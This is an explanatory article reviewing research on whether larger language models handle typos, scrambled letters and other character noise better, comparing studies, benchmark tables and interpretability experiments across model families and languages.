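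Before the first layer, the scrambled word's representation was unrelated to the correct word's. The similarity grew through the layers, and by the last layer it was close to 1 if a quarter of the inner letters had moved, but only about 0.5 if all of them had. As step 2 suggests, the more scrambled a word was, the more its last piece attended to the word's own pieces. A few attention heads accounted for much of this effect.

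A model might restore a word inside its layers without ever using it. Yang and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, again with correctly spelled text fed in one character at a time. They first checked whether the original words reappeared. At each layer, they found the five vocabulary tokens closest to the model's internal state at each character's position, then counted how many of the text's normal tokens were among them. At the best layer, the share was about 96% in Gemma, 56% to 71% in Llama and 51% to 55% in Qwen, depending on the test.

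They then removed the restored words. A word corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so for each character in the word they calculated how far its numbers pointed in that direction and subtracted that part:

new numbers = old numbers − (old numbers · word direction) × word direction

The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to the word's direction unchanged. Yang and colleagues applied it at every layer from a chosen one through the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers, where the words first appear, but hardly changed when they started late, presumably because the model had already used the words. Starting early also alters more layers, which may explain some of the extra harm. But the result for Llama is hard to explain that way. Llama restored only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest later, yet removing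 the early ones was very damaging, while removing words at the later stage did little.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues prevented the characters of a word from attending to one another. Blocking this attention in just the first five layers reduced the number of restored words in all three models. Accuracy dropped substantially when the block ran from the early layers to the end, and much less when it began later. This is good evidence that models assemble words from their pieces early on and need the result. It doesn't show how they overrule a wrong letter, because the text contained none. The removal and blocking experiments also don't show whether size matters, since the three models come from different families.

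Tsuji and colleagues did look for parts of the model that respond to wrong letters. They compared each neuron's activity on three versions of a definition: the correct one, one with a typo, and one with correct spelling but as many tokens as the typo version. For "a young swan", these might contain "young", "you" + "neg", and "y" + "oung". A neuron's typo score was

typo score = activity with the typo − the higher of its activities on the two correct versions

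so a neuron that merely responds to fragmentation scores low. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

Every model had many typo neurons in its middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many near the beginning, and the Llama and Qwen2.5 models had many near the end. Earlier research had found that the first and last layers mostly process neighbouring tokens, while the middle layers process wider context. Tsuji and colleagues therefore suggest that models use both neighbouring tokens and wider context to repair typos, and that the middle layers are the most important for this.

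Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma model reduced accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. However, switching off the typo neurons also reduced that model's accuracy on clean definitions, from 100% to 84%. In six of the ten models, accuracy fell more on clean text than on text with typos. These neurons therefore probably help to recognise words in general, not just words with typos, and are more active when a word is hard to recognise.

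The two studies disagree about how much context helps. Wang and colleagues replaced the surrounding words with underscores and found that scrambled words were still recovered almost as well. Their choice of words may explain this. A long word with all its letters and both ends in place is usually identifiable by itself, whereas a short word with a wrong letter may not be. Their measure also misses any help from the words that follow, because the last piece of a word in this kind of model receives information only from earlier text.

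Models often write out a corrected version of a garbled problem before solving it, but Zhuo and colleagues found that the repair mostly happens before they write it. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote its corrections in whole words or large pieces of words rather than letter by letter, as if it had already recovered them. Telling it not to rewrite the problem lowered its accuracy only from 48.2% to 47.6% when 30% of words had typos, and by about 3 points when 30% of words had shuffled letters.

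### Why a larger model might restore words better

The word "hospital" has 441 different misspellings that are one typing error away, counting every letter that could be substituted or inserted. Even a very large collection of text will contain most of these rarely or never, so a model can't simply memorise them. It has to learn which letters its tokens contain and how those letters combine into words, for tens of thousands of words, with the same parameters that store its grammar and its knowledge of the world. A larger model has more neurons and attention heads to spare for uncommon patterns like these. It usually has more layers too, so it can use several to restore a word and still have plenty left to work on the question.

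This explanation is plausible, and a few measurements from inside the models support it. Yang and colleagues compared how well three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Gemma 2 restore words. In both families, the larger models restored more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy when reading single characters. How early a model restores words may matter more than how many it restores. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B eventually restored 70% of the words, most of them late, and lost 35.8 points of accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B never restored more than 54% but lost only 2.3 points.

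Mistral 7B is again an exception. Yang and colleagues found that it restored words about as well as Qwen2.5 7B, yet its accuracy collapsed. Restoring the words is evidently not enough if the later layers can't use them. Yang and colleagues found nothing in the two models' designs that explains the difference.

The experiments by Tsuji and colleagues also suggest that larger models have more spare capacity. In each family, switching off the typo neurons lowered the smallest model's score most. With one typo in the definition, doing so lowered Gemma 2's score by 13 points at 2 billion parameters, 3 at 9 billion and 4 at 27 billion. Qwen2.5 lost 21 points at 3 billion parameters and 11 to 13 at the larger sizes. Scores on clean text fell in much the same way, so the larger models' spare capacity is probably general and also helps with typos.

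A similar difference appeared when the number of typos rose from one to 16. In most of the models, many more neurons began to respond strongly, but the number of such neurons did not grow in the largest Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. Tsuji and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these models can handle many typos with the same neurons that handle one. They ran each experiment only once, so this is weak evidence at most.

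Tsuji and colleagues' results for attention heads are harder to interpret. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text. Switching off these heads in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lowered its accuracy on definitions with a typo from 86% to 75%, while switching off random heads lowered it to 80%. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models, switching off random heads did more damage. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that small models depend more on these particular heads. But in most of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, switching off either set left accuracy very low even on text without typos, so the comparison can't show whether these heads help those models handle typos.

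One observation seems to contradict the idea that larger models restore words more fully. In the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that heavily scrambled words grew steadily more similar to the originals up to the last layer. In the 70-billion model, the similarity rose and then fell in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model stops restoring such words and treats them as something unrelated. But they did not test whether the model could still answer questions about the text. Llama 3.1 70B solved 36% of the mathematics problems from Zhuo and colleagues with every word scrambled, which it could hardly have done if it had stopped restoring most of the words. A large model may instead restore and use a word in its earlier layers, then use the later layers for other work.

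## The case that size does not remove the weakness

Supporters of this view can accept most of the evidence in the previous section. They argue that a large increase in size may only slightly reduce the performance lost to typos and character noise. In a few tests, the larger model lost more than the smaller one.

### Small improvements from large increases in size

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to test the assumption that making models larger will stop small changes in a prompt from affecting their answers. The program alters questions from existing tests in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, then runs models on both versions. The main comparison uses six multiple-choice tests: MMLU and tests of school science, mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and common misconceptions.

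One group of alterations changes the words of a question by adding typos, leaving out common words such as "the", adding spaces around punctuation or runs of spaces elsewhere, and joining or splitting words. The other groups pad the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, add material such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. The headline figure for each group is the number of points lost to its most damaging alteration, so the first group's figure doesn't always measure the effect of typos.

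At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than in ordinary typing. Still, the questions apparently remained answerable. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos or with missing, joined or split words, and found only five that had lost crucial information. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost, worst word-level change | Points lost, typos only | Relative drop, typos only |
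|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 9.27 | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 7.54 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 9.32 | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 7.08 | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 7.49 | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 4.28 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 9.32 | 12.6% |

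Typos were the most damaging word-level change for every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, for which runs of extra spaces were worse.

Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters, or three doublings, reduced Qwen3's loss by only 1.7 points, about 0.6 points per doubling. At that rate, eliminating the loss would take another 13 doublings, to roughly 260 trillion parameters. This calculation illustrates how little the extra size helped, but it rests on three models and isn't a forecast.

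Even so, the larger models lost less performance. Each step up in size reduced the loss in Qwen3, and Llama 3.1's relative drop was about half as large at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters saved Qwen3 only one point in Brittlebench, compared with 13.5 points in the experiments by Zhuo and colleagues when 30% of words had typos. Differences between the tests may explain much of this gap, because Zhuo and colleagues used harsher typos and problems without answer options, which are hard to answer correctly by guessing.

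The losses also varied widely from one test to another. Romanou and colleagues estimated the resulting uncertainty in the average loss by repeatedly drawing six tests at random from their set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average. For the worst word-level change, the 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 17.5 points for Qwen3 4B and from 3.2 to 15.6 for Qwen3 32B. These intervals overlap, but one model could still be more robust than the other, because both were given the same tests and may do badly on the same ones. An interval for the difference between the models would settle this, but Romanou and colleagues do not report one.

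In other parts of Brittlebench, the benefit of size disappeared. On MMLU and the tests of misconceptions and graduate-level science, Llama 3.1 70B lost 6.5 points under the worst word-level change, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.0. Three small models from other families, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, lost between 2.8 and 6.0 points on these tests, less than any of the Qwen3 models did. Low scores on the unaltered questions, which leave little accuracy to lose, probably explain some of this.

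More surprisingly, when the prompt included a few solved examples before the question, typos lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 18.3 points, about twice the drop for the 8-billion-parameter model (8.8) or the 4-billion one (9.0). This is the clearest case in Brittlebench of a larger model losing more. A low starting score can't explain it, because the 32-billion model had the highest accuracy of the three on clean prompts. But it is one result, and the same model lost only 3.6 points when common words were missing and nothing under the other word-level changes. Romanou and colleagues do not explain the result, but typos may have disrupted how the model presented its answers as well as its understanding of the questions.

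They also argue that instability persists at every size. For each model, they looked at whether it answered the same question correctly under every alteration, then split the variation in its results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It covers every kind of alteration, not just typos.

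Two models with similar brittleness scores can still differ in how often they change their answers, because the score is a share of total variance. Total variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy. It is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. If both have a brittleness score of one half, the variance between versions is 0.125 for the weaker model and 0.045 for the stronger one, which makes the stronger model much more stable.

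Two large models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, also took tests without answer options. On short programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their code, for example by putting a space in the middle of a variable name, and the programs failed to run. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B fell from 65.1% to 50.2% and Llama 3.3 70B from 53.8% to 50.5%.

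Large models can fail badly on these tests, but Romanou and colleagues ran no smaller models on them, so the results don't show whether smaller models would do worse. The clean scores are also strangely low. Zhuo and colleagues measured 95.8% for Qwen3 32B on the same mathematics problems, 31 points higher than in Brittlebench. Something about Brittlebench's prompts or scoring must have lowered the clean scores, and it may also have distorted the effect of the noise.

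### Commercial models still lose accuracy

Developers of commercial models have combined large size with plenty of data and extensive tuning, so if typos still cause errors in these models, size has not removed the weakness in practice. The models' sizes are secret, however, so researchers can't use them to measure how much size contributes.

In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least to typos, 4.3 points, while GPT-5 lost 9.3, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Part of GPT-5's loss may have little to do with spelling, because correctly spelled paraphrases lowered its score by 4.6 to 5.7 points and adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7. Neither change lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 or any Qwen3 model by more than 1.2 points. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and scored below Qwen3 4B on clean inputs, so its results probably understate its ability.

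Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used fewer typos. (They are a different team from Zhuo and colleagues.) They put one typo in 10% of words, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, choose the more sensible way to do a physical task, pick the best continuation of a text and solve school mathematics problems. These are the averages across the four tasks:

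| Model | Questions per task | Clean accuracy | Points lost, neighbouring key | Points lost, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 100 | 90.8% | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 87.8% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1,000 | 86.9% | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 80.4% | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 69.6% | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 58.8% | 11.2 | 12.9 |

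Zhu and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the weakness. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighbouring-key errors, slightly more than the older GPT-4o, although GPT-5.4 was more accurate on clean text. On some tasks it was no more robust than much weaker models. On the questions about passages, GPT-5.4 lost 11 points to neighbouring-key errors, compared with 7 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Qwen3.5 9B. On the physical tasks, GPT-5.4 lost 16 points and the four small models lost 14 to 17.

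On average, the commercial models still held up better. With swapped letters, they lost 5 or 6 points, while the small models lost 13 to 17. The commercial models started with the highest scores, so a lack of room to fall can't explain their smaller losses. Qwen3.5 9B had almost the same clean accuracy as GPT-4o but lost nearly three times as much to swapped letters. GPT-4o may well be larger, but it was also trained differently, so we can't tell from the table whether size or training made the difference.

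The small samples for the commercial models make the individual task results uncertain. With 100 questions, a single answer changes the score by a full point, and GPT-5.4's score on choosing a continuation rose by 3 points when letters were swapped. The gap between 5 and 17 points on average is too large to be luck, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o could be.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, whose size is known. On 100 mathematics problems, its score fell from 92% by 13 points with swapped letters and by 1 point with neighbouring-key errors. On a second sample of 100, it fell from 95% by 16 and 5 points respectively. Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points with swapped letters and 18 with neighbouring-key errors on the same kind of problem. On questions about passages, the smaller model lost 8 to 11 points and the larger one lost almost nothing. The larger model therefore lost roughly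 half as much to swapped letters on mathematics and far less in the other tests, though the two models come from slightly different releases. Some of its remaining loss on mathematics may come from damaged numbers, which no model could restore.

Llama 3.3 70B had more trouble outside these two tasks. On harder algebra problems, its score fell from 68% to 60% with swapped letters and to 62% with neighbouring-key errors. However, adding harmless filler such as "um" also lowered the score, to 64%, so half or more of those losses could be chance. On Chinese school mathematics, its score fell from 94% to 64% when Zhu and colleagues replaced characters with others that have nearby numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. But people don't mistype Chinese this way, and the wrong character gives a reader few clues about the right one.

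Even very light noise seemed to lower MMLU scores in *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions with a single typo in 5% of the words. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper and presumably smaller relative of GPT-4o, fell from 82.10% to 74.85%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model that reasons before answering, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%.

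If one typo in 20 words lowers a widely used model's score by 7 points, ordinary typing is enough to cause many errors. But losses this large are hard to reconcile with other results. When Suresh and colleagues raised the rate from 5% to 75% of words, GPT-4o mini fell only to 68.78%, which is less than double the initial loss. And in Brittlebench, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points across six tests with typos in about half the words, much less than the 16 it lost in Suresh and colleagues' study with typos in 5% of words. Something other than the typos may have contributed to the initial drop.

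Memorisation is one possible explanation. MMLU has been public since 2020, and a model that has memorised a question's exact wording may fail to match it when it contains a typo. When Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that might have been in the training data, accuracy still fell, but less steeply.

The studies in this section found that the weakness persisted in commercial models up to GPT-5.4. None of them tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how much of it remains in the newest models.

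### A larger model that lost more in Korean

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a benefit of size. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into blocks that each represent a syllable. People type the letters one at a time and the computer assembles the blocks, so a typo can change a block into another valid one or break it apart. For example, typing the letters of the first block of 감기 ("a cold") in the wrong order leaves them separate, as in ㄱㅁㅏ기.

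Lee and Lee applied five kinds of typo to KMMLU, a set of 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean exams. They altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question (or of the spaces, when the typo was a missing space) and left the answer options unchanged. A Korean word usually has several syllables, so the percentage of words damaged would be higher than the percentage of syllables. They repeated the test on about 8,000 mathematics problems that have no answer options.

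Two of their models, EXAONE 3.5 2.4B and 7.8B, come from the same family, made by the Korean company LG. This is how many points each lost, averaged over the five typo rates:

| Typo | Exams, 2.4B | Exams, 7.8B | Mathematics, 2.4B | Mathematics, 7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Missing final consonant | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Repeated letter | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
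| Transposed letters | 3.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Missing space | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On the exam questions, the larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one with every kind of typo. The gap was widest for transposed letters, and at the highest typo rate the larger model's loss reached 10 points. Its higher clean accuracy (47.2%, compared with 41.9%) doesn't fully explain this, because its relative drop was also larger. For transposed letters, the relative drop was 12% for the larger model and 8% for the smaller one. Lee and Lee conclude that scale alone does not protect a model from typos inside syllables.

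Lucky guesses account for part of the result, because guessing alone would score 25%. The smaller model had only 16.9 points to lose above that level, and the larger one had 22.2. The two models lost nearly the same share of those points to neighbouring-key errors (17% and 16%), missing consonants (18% each) and repeated letters (8% and 9%). Only transposed letters still hurt the larger model clearly more, removing 26% of its above-chance score compared with 21% for the smaller one.

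In mathematics, however, where guessing hardly affects the results, the larger model lost slightly fewer points to every kind of typo. It also started from a higher score, so its relative drops were clearly smaller. Transposed letters reduced its score by 19% and the smaller model's by 23%. The reversal therefore depends on one kind of typo in one kind of test. Transposed letters are also fairly rare. They made up about 4% of the keyboard errors in a large collection of real Korean errors that Lee and Lee examined, while wrong letters made up 40%.

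Lee and Lee also tested two much larger models on the exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Typos inside syllables again lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did in both models. They take this as a sign that the weakness isn't a matter of scale. But they present the results only in a chart, without exact figures, and they compare kinds of typo rather than model sizes. Typos inside syllables can be the most damaging kind at every size even if a large model loses much less accuracy to them than a small one.

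In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that if developers improve their models only on clean test questions, the gap in answer quality between lawyers and people representing themselves in court could widen. Lawyers write tidy prompts, whereas people representing themselves may leave out facts, misunderstand the law and make typos. In the EXAONE results on the Korean exams, the gap between clean and damaged questions did widen with model size, because transposed letters lowered the larger model's accuracy more. But a person making those mistakes would still have done better with the larger model, which answered 41.4% of the damaged questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the smaller one.

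### Comparisons that found no clear pattern

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) compared 12 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and robustness. The study put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words of multiple-choice questions, and separately doubled or removed letters. On MMLU, typos hurt Phi-3.5-mini most, lowering its accuracy by 10.6%. On a test of reasoning about long stories, Phi-4, the largest model at 14 billion parameters, had the largest drop, 9.8%. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, did slightly better with typos than without.

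Both Phi models learned largely from text written by other models, and Kodavali and Singh suspect that this exposed them to little careless writing. If so, the models' results reflect their training more than their size.

This study is a weak test of whether size helps, because it mostly compares models from different families. Some of the small models' apparent robustness may also be luck. Gemma 2 2B scored higher with typos than without on a hard version of MMLU with ten answer options. Typos are unlikely to have helped it understand the questions, so it probably guessed many of its answers in both conditions.

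Kodavali and Singh found that larger Gemma models coped slightly better than smaller ones with doubled letters on MMLU. But the 7-billion-parameter model they tested belongs to the first generation of Gemma and the 2-billion one to the second, so they differ in more than size. They tested nothing above 14 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Their results are good evidence that a buyer can't judge a small model's tolerance of typos from its size, but they provide little evidence about what happens when one family grows from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

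### Why the weakness might persist at any size

One reason larger models may still struggle with typos is that a larger model with the same tokenizer as a smaller one receives the same unfamiliar pieces of a misspelled word. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that developers need to change how models represent text, for example by letting them process unfamiliar words as single letters or bytes.

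Zhu and colleagues support this with an experiment on what goes wrong inside the four small models. A misspelled word gives the model the wrong tokens and also changes the pattern of attention between tokens. The researchers ran each model on correct and misspelled versions of 100 mathematics problems, then replaced the attention pattern, the token representations, or both in the misspelled run with those from the correct run.

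Restoring only the attention pattern lowered accuracy further in three of the four models. Restoring only the token representations clearly helped in just one, Llama 3.1 8B, where it recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% in three models. The fourth, Qwen3.5 9B, had lost too little accuracy for a reliable estimate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of damage depend on each other, so repairing only one is likely to fail.

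This may explain why typos are hard to repair in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a larger model, so it doesn't show that larger models have the same difficulty. Other results suggest that large models handle unfamiliar tokens quite well. Zhuo and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost less than 3 points when it had to read correctly spelled problems one character at a time. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, errors typical of scanned text split words into more pieces than swapped letters did, but hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B. The tokenizer may therefore make typos harder for every model but not set a fixed limit on how well larger models can cope.

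Zhu and colleagues also had a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, try to correct the damaged questions before a smaller model answered them. On questions about passages, this recovered all the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors but none of the accuracy lost to swapped letters. On mathematics problems, it recovered none of the accuracy lost to either kind of typo. They take this as evidence that the correcting model's failure isn't due to a lack of capacity.

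That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the same large model's own results, because it solved about 90% of the mathematics problems with neighbouring-key errors when it answered them itself. Yet the smaller model scored only 48% on the large model's rewritten versions, the same as with the typos, compared with 69% on clean text. A model that can solve a misspelled problem should be able to write a usable version of it, so the rewriting step probably failed for some reason other than the limits of a 70-billion-parameter model.

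## The case that training matters more than size

Two models with the same number of parameters can lose very different amounts of accuracy to typos. Supporters of this view conclude that training, especially the text a model learns from, affects typo tolerance more than size does. If they are right, larger models may tolerate typos better mainly because developers also train them better and on more text.

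### Models of the same size

An early example from machine translation is *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024), which compared older models of 74 to 235 million parameters with newer ones that were mostly far larger. From English to French, the older model and the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB scored almost the same on clean text. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word, however, would lower the older model's score by about 71 points on a common quality scale, NLLB's by about 22 and GPT-3.5's by about 4. Models of nearly equal size also differed widely. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated noise about as well as the 3.3-billion version, while M2M, with 1.2 billion, did almost as badly as the older model. Even a 600-million-parameter NLLB, distilled from a much larger one, did better than M2M. Peters and Martins did not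 settle what caused these differences.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found similar gaps among 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models had to match requests to a voice assistant, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", with one of 60 labels. The researchers then replaced, added or dropped random letters in 500 requests. Four instruction-tuned or reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters did as follows:

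| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

Typos reduced Qwen2's accuracy nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5, its successor of the same size. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2, so the result fits the idea that more training data helps. But Ganesh and colleagues did not look for a cause, and the two models were almost equally accurate on the requests with typos. They differed mainly on clean text, where Qwen2 got 47 more requests right, and those may have been its lowest-confidence answers. The ratio of nine is also uncertain, because Qwen2.5's loss of 1.3 points is only six or seven requests and the researchers drew the typos only once.

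The DeepSeek model's large loss may come largely from the test's 20-token limit on answers rather than from trouble reading misspelt words. The limit applied to every model, but DeepSeek reasons in writing before it answers. A smaller DeepSeek model used all 20 tokens on reasoning and scored zero even on clean text. Typos may have made the 7-billion-parameter model write more before answering.

The two Phi models are another possible example, since Kodavali and Singh suspect they were trained on too little careless writing. On the long stories, Phi-4 had the largest drop with ordinary typos, doubled letters (6.9%) and missing letters (7.3%). However, typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU about as much as Phi-3.5-mini's, even though Meta trained Llama largely on web pages. So a lack of careless writing can't be the only reason for a large loss.

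### Real typos from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi compared models of different sizes and families in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They searched Wikipedia edit histories for words that an editor had replaced with a word one letter different, and used them to build WikiTypo, a list of tens of thousands of misspellings and their corrections in six languages.

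They fine-tuned nine models on clean text for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and sorting requests by intent. In the first and last of these tasks, they replaced 9% to 15% of the test words with misspellings from WikiTypo. The models lost this many points:

| Model | Parameters | Sentence pairs | Names | Requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
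| mBERT | 0.18 billion | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.58 |
| XLM-R | 0.28 billion | 6.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.29 |
| mT5 | 0.3 billion | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.47 |
| mT5 | 0.58 billion | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.95 |
| mT5 | 1.2 billion | 5.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.76 |
| mT5 | 3.7 billion | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.64 |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.27 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 3.67 |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 5.4 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 4.27 |

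(The last column averages the tasks within each language first, so it can differ from the average of the three columns before it. Falcon and BLOOM each skipped two languages that they don't support.)

The largest mT5 model lost the least accuracy under noise. The smallest lost the second least, according to the averages reported by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, although they describe it as the most vulnerable. The 580-million-parameter model lost the most, and the loss shrank with each step up in size from there. The smallest model also had less accuracy to lose, since it judged only 69% of the clean sentence pairs correctly, while the others judged at least 79% correctly.

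Falcon and BLOOM lost more on average than any mT5 model, although they are larger than all but one of the mT5 models. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of training text, because mT5's collection contains 2,733 billion tokens of English, compared with 750 billion for Falcon and 112 billion for BLOOM. They also point to the training method. Falcon and BLOOM learned to predict the next token, so they read from left to right and can't use the words after a name to recognise it, whereas the BERT-like models learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides.

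The amount of training text is a weak explanation, because mT5 was trained on only about half as much English as BLOOM. Google trained each size of mT5 on about 1 trillion tokens, less than 6% of them English. That comes to roughly 57 billion English tokens, a small part of the English text Google had collected.

The training method fits the results better, because Falcon and BLOOM did especially badly at finding names. But the typos in that task came from a program that imitates slips on a keyboard, because WikiTypo, which comes from Wikipedia, contains few misspelt names. The differences were much smaller on the sentence pairs, which contained real typos, and Falcon and BLOOM did only slightly worse there than their size would suggest. In the four languages BLOOM supports, it lost 5.4 points, compared with 5.3 for the 3.7-billion-parameter mT5 and 4.6 for the largest mT5. In Falcon's four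 languages, Falcon lost 5.7 points and the same two mT5 models lost 5.5 and 4.4.

### Typos that a model may have seen before

If models learn to cope with typos by reading them, common typos should do less harm than strange ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in English, German, French and Hindi. They compared MulTypo's realistic typos with misspellings from WikiTypo and with typos from a generator that ignores the keyboard. With a typo rate of 70%, the model scored as follows:

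| Task | Random typos | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Translation | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| Sentence pairs | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Exam questions | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |

MulTypo's typos did the least harm in every task, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's training text contained similar ones. At a typo rate of 10%, the model scored about 53 or 54 in mathematics with MulTypo or WikiTypo typos but 47 with random ones, which also fits this explanation.

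The results at 70% are harder to reconcile with this explanation. People made the errors in WikiTypo, so these errors should be the most familiar to the models, yet they did more harm than random typos in four of the five tasks. Zhao and colleagues point out that some WikiTypo entries replace a word with another of a different meaning, which may partly explain the result. A model can't undo such a change, however many typos it was trained on.

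The gap of nearly 27 points between MulTypo and random typos in mathematics may also have a simpler cause, which is that the random typos changed numbers and made many of the problems impossible to solve. MulTypo never changes a number or the first letter of a word, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the random generator followed the same rules. Changed numbers would explain why the gap was so much wider in mathematics than elsewhere.

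Damaged numbers are less likely to explain the gap in reading comprehension. Zhao and colleagues also found this gap when they repeated the comparison with Qwen3 4B, with random typos doing significantly more harm at all three typo rates. On sentence pairs and exam questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But an intact first letter could make a word easier to recognise even for a model that had never seen the typo. A better test would be to count how often each misspelling occurs in a model's training text, then check whether the rare ones do more harm. Researchers could do this with OLMo 2, whose training text is public.

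### The same model in different languages

A model has the same number of parameters whichever language it reads, but it has usually read far more English than Hindi. Any difference in how well it handles typos in the two languages must therefore come from something other than size. For the five languages that appeared in all of their tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured these relative drops with typos in 10% of words:

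| Family | English | German | French | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −2.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10.0% |

(The negative figure means that Gemma's English score rose slightly.)

Typos lowered scores more in Hindi than in the three European languages in every model family, and by a wide margin in Gemma. This is some of the better evidence that training matters, although Qwen3 handled typos in Arabic as well as in English. The amount of text can't explain everything, because Russian is common online, yet typos lowered Russian scores by 11.9% in Gemma and 15.8% in OLMo, compared with 4.7% in Qwen3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models also cope better with the Latin alphabet.

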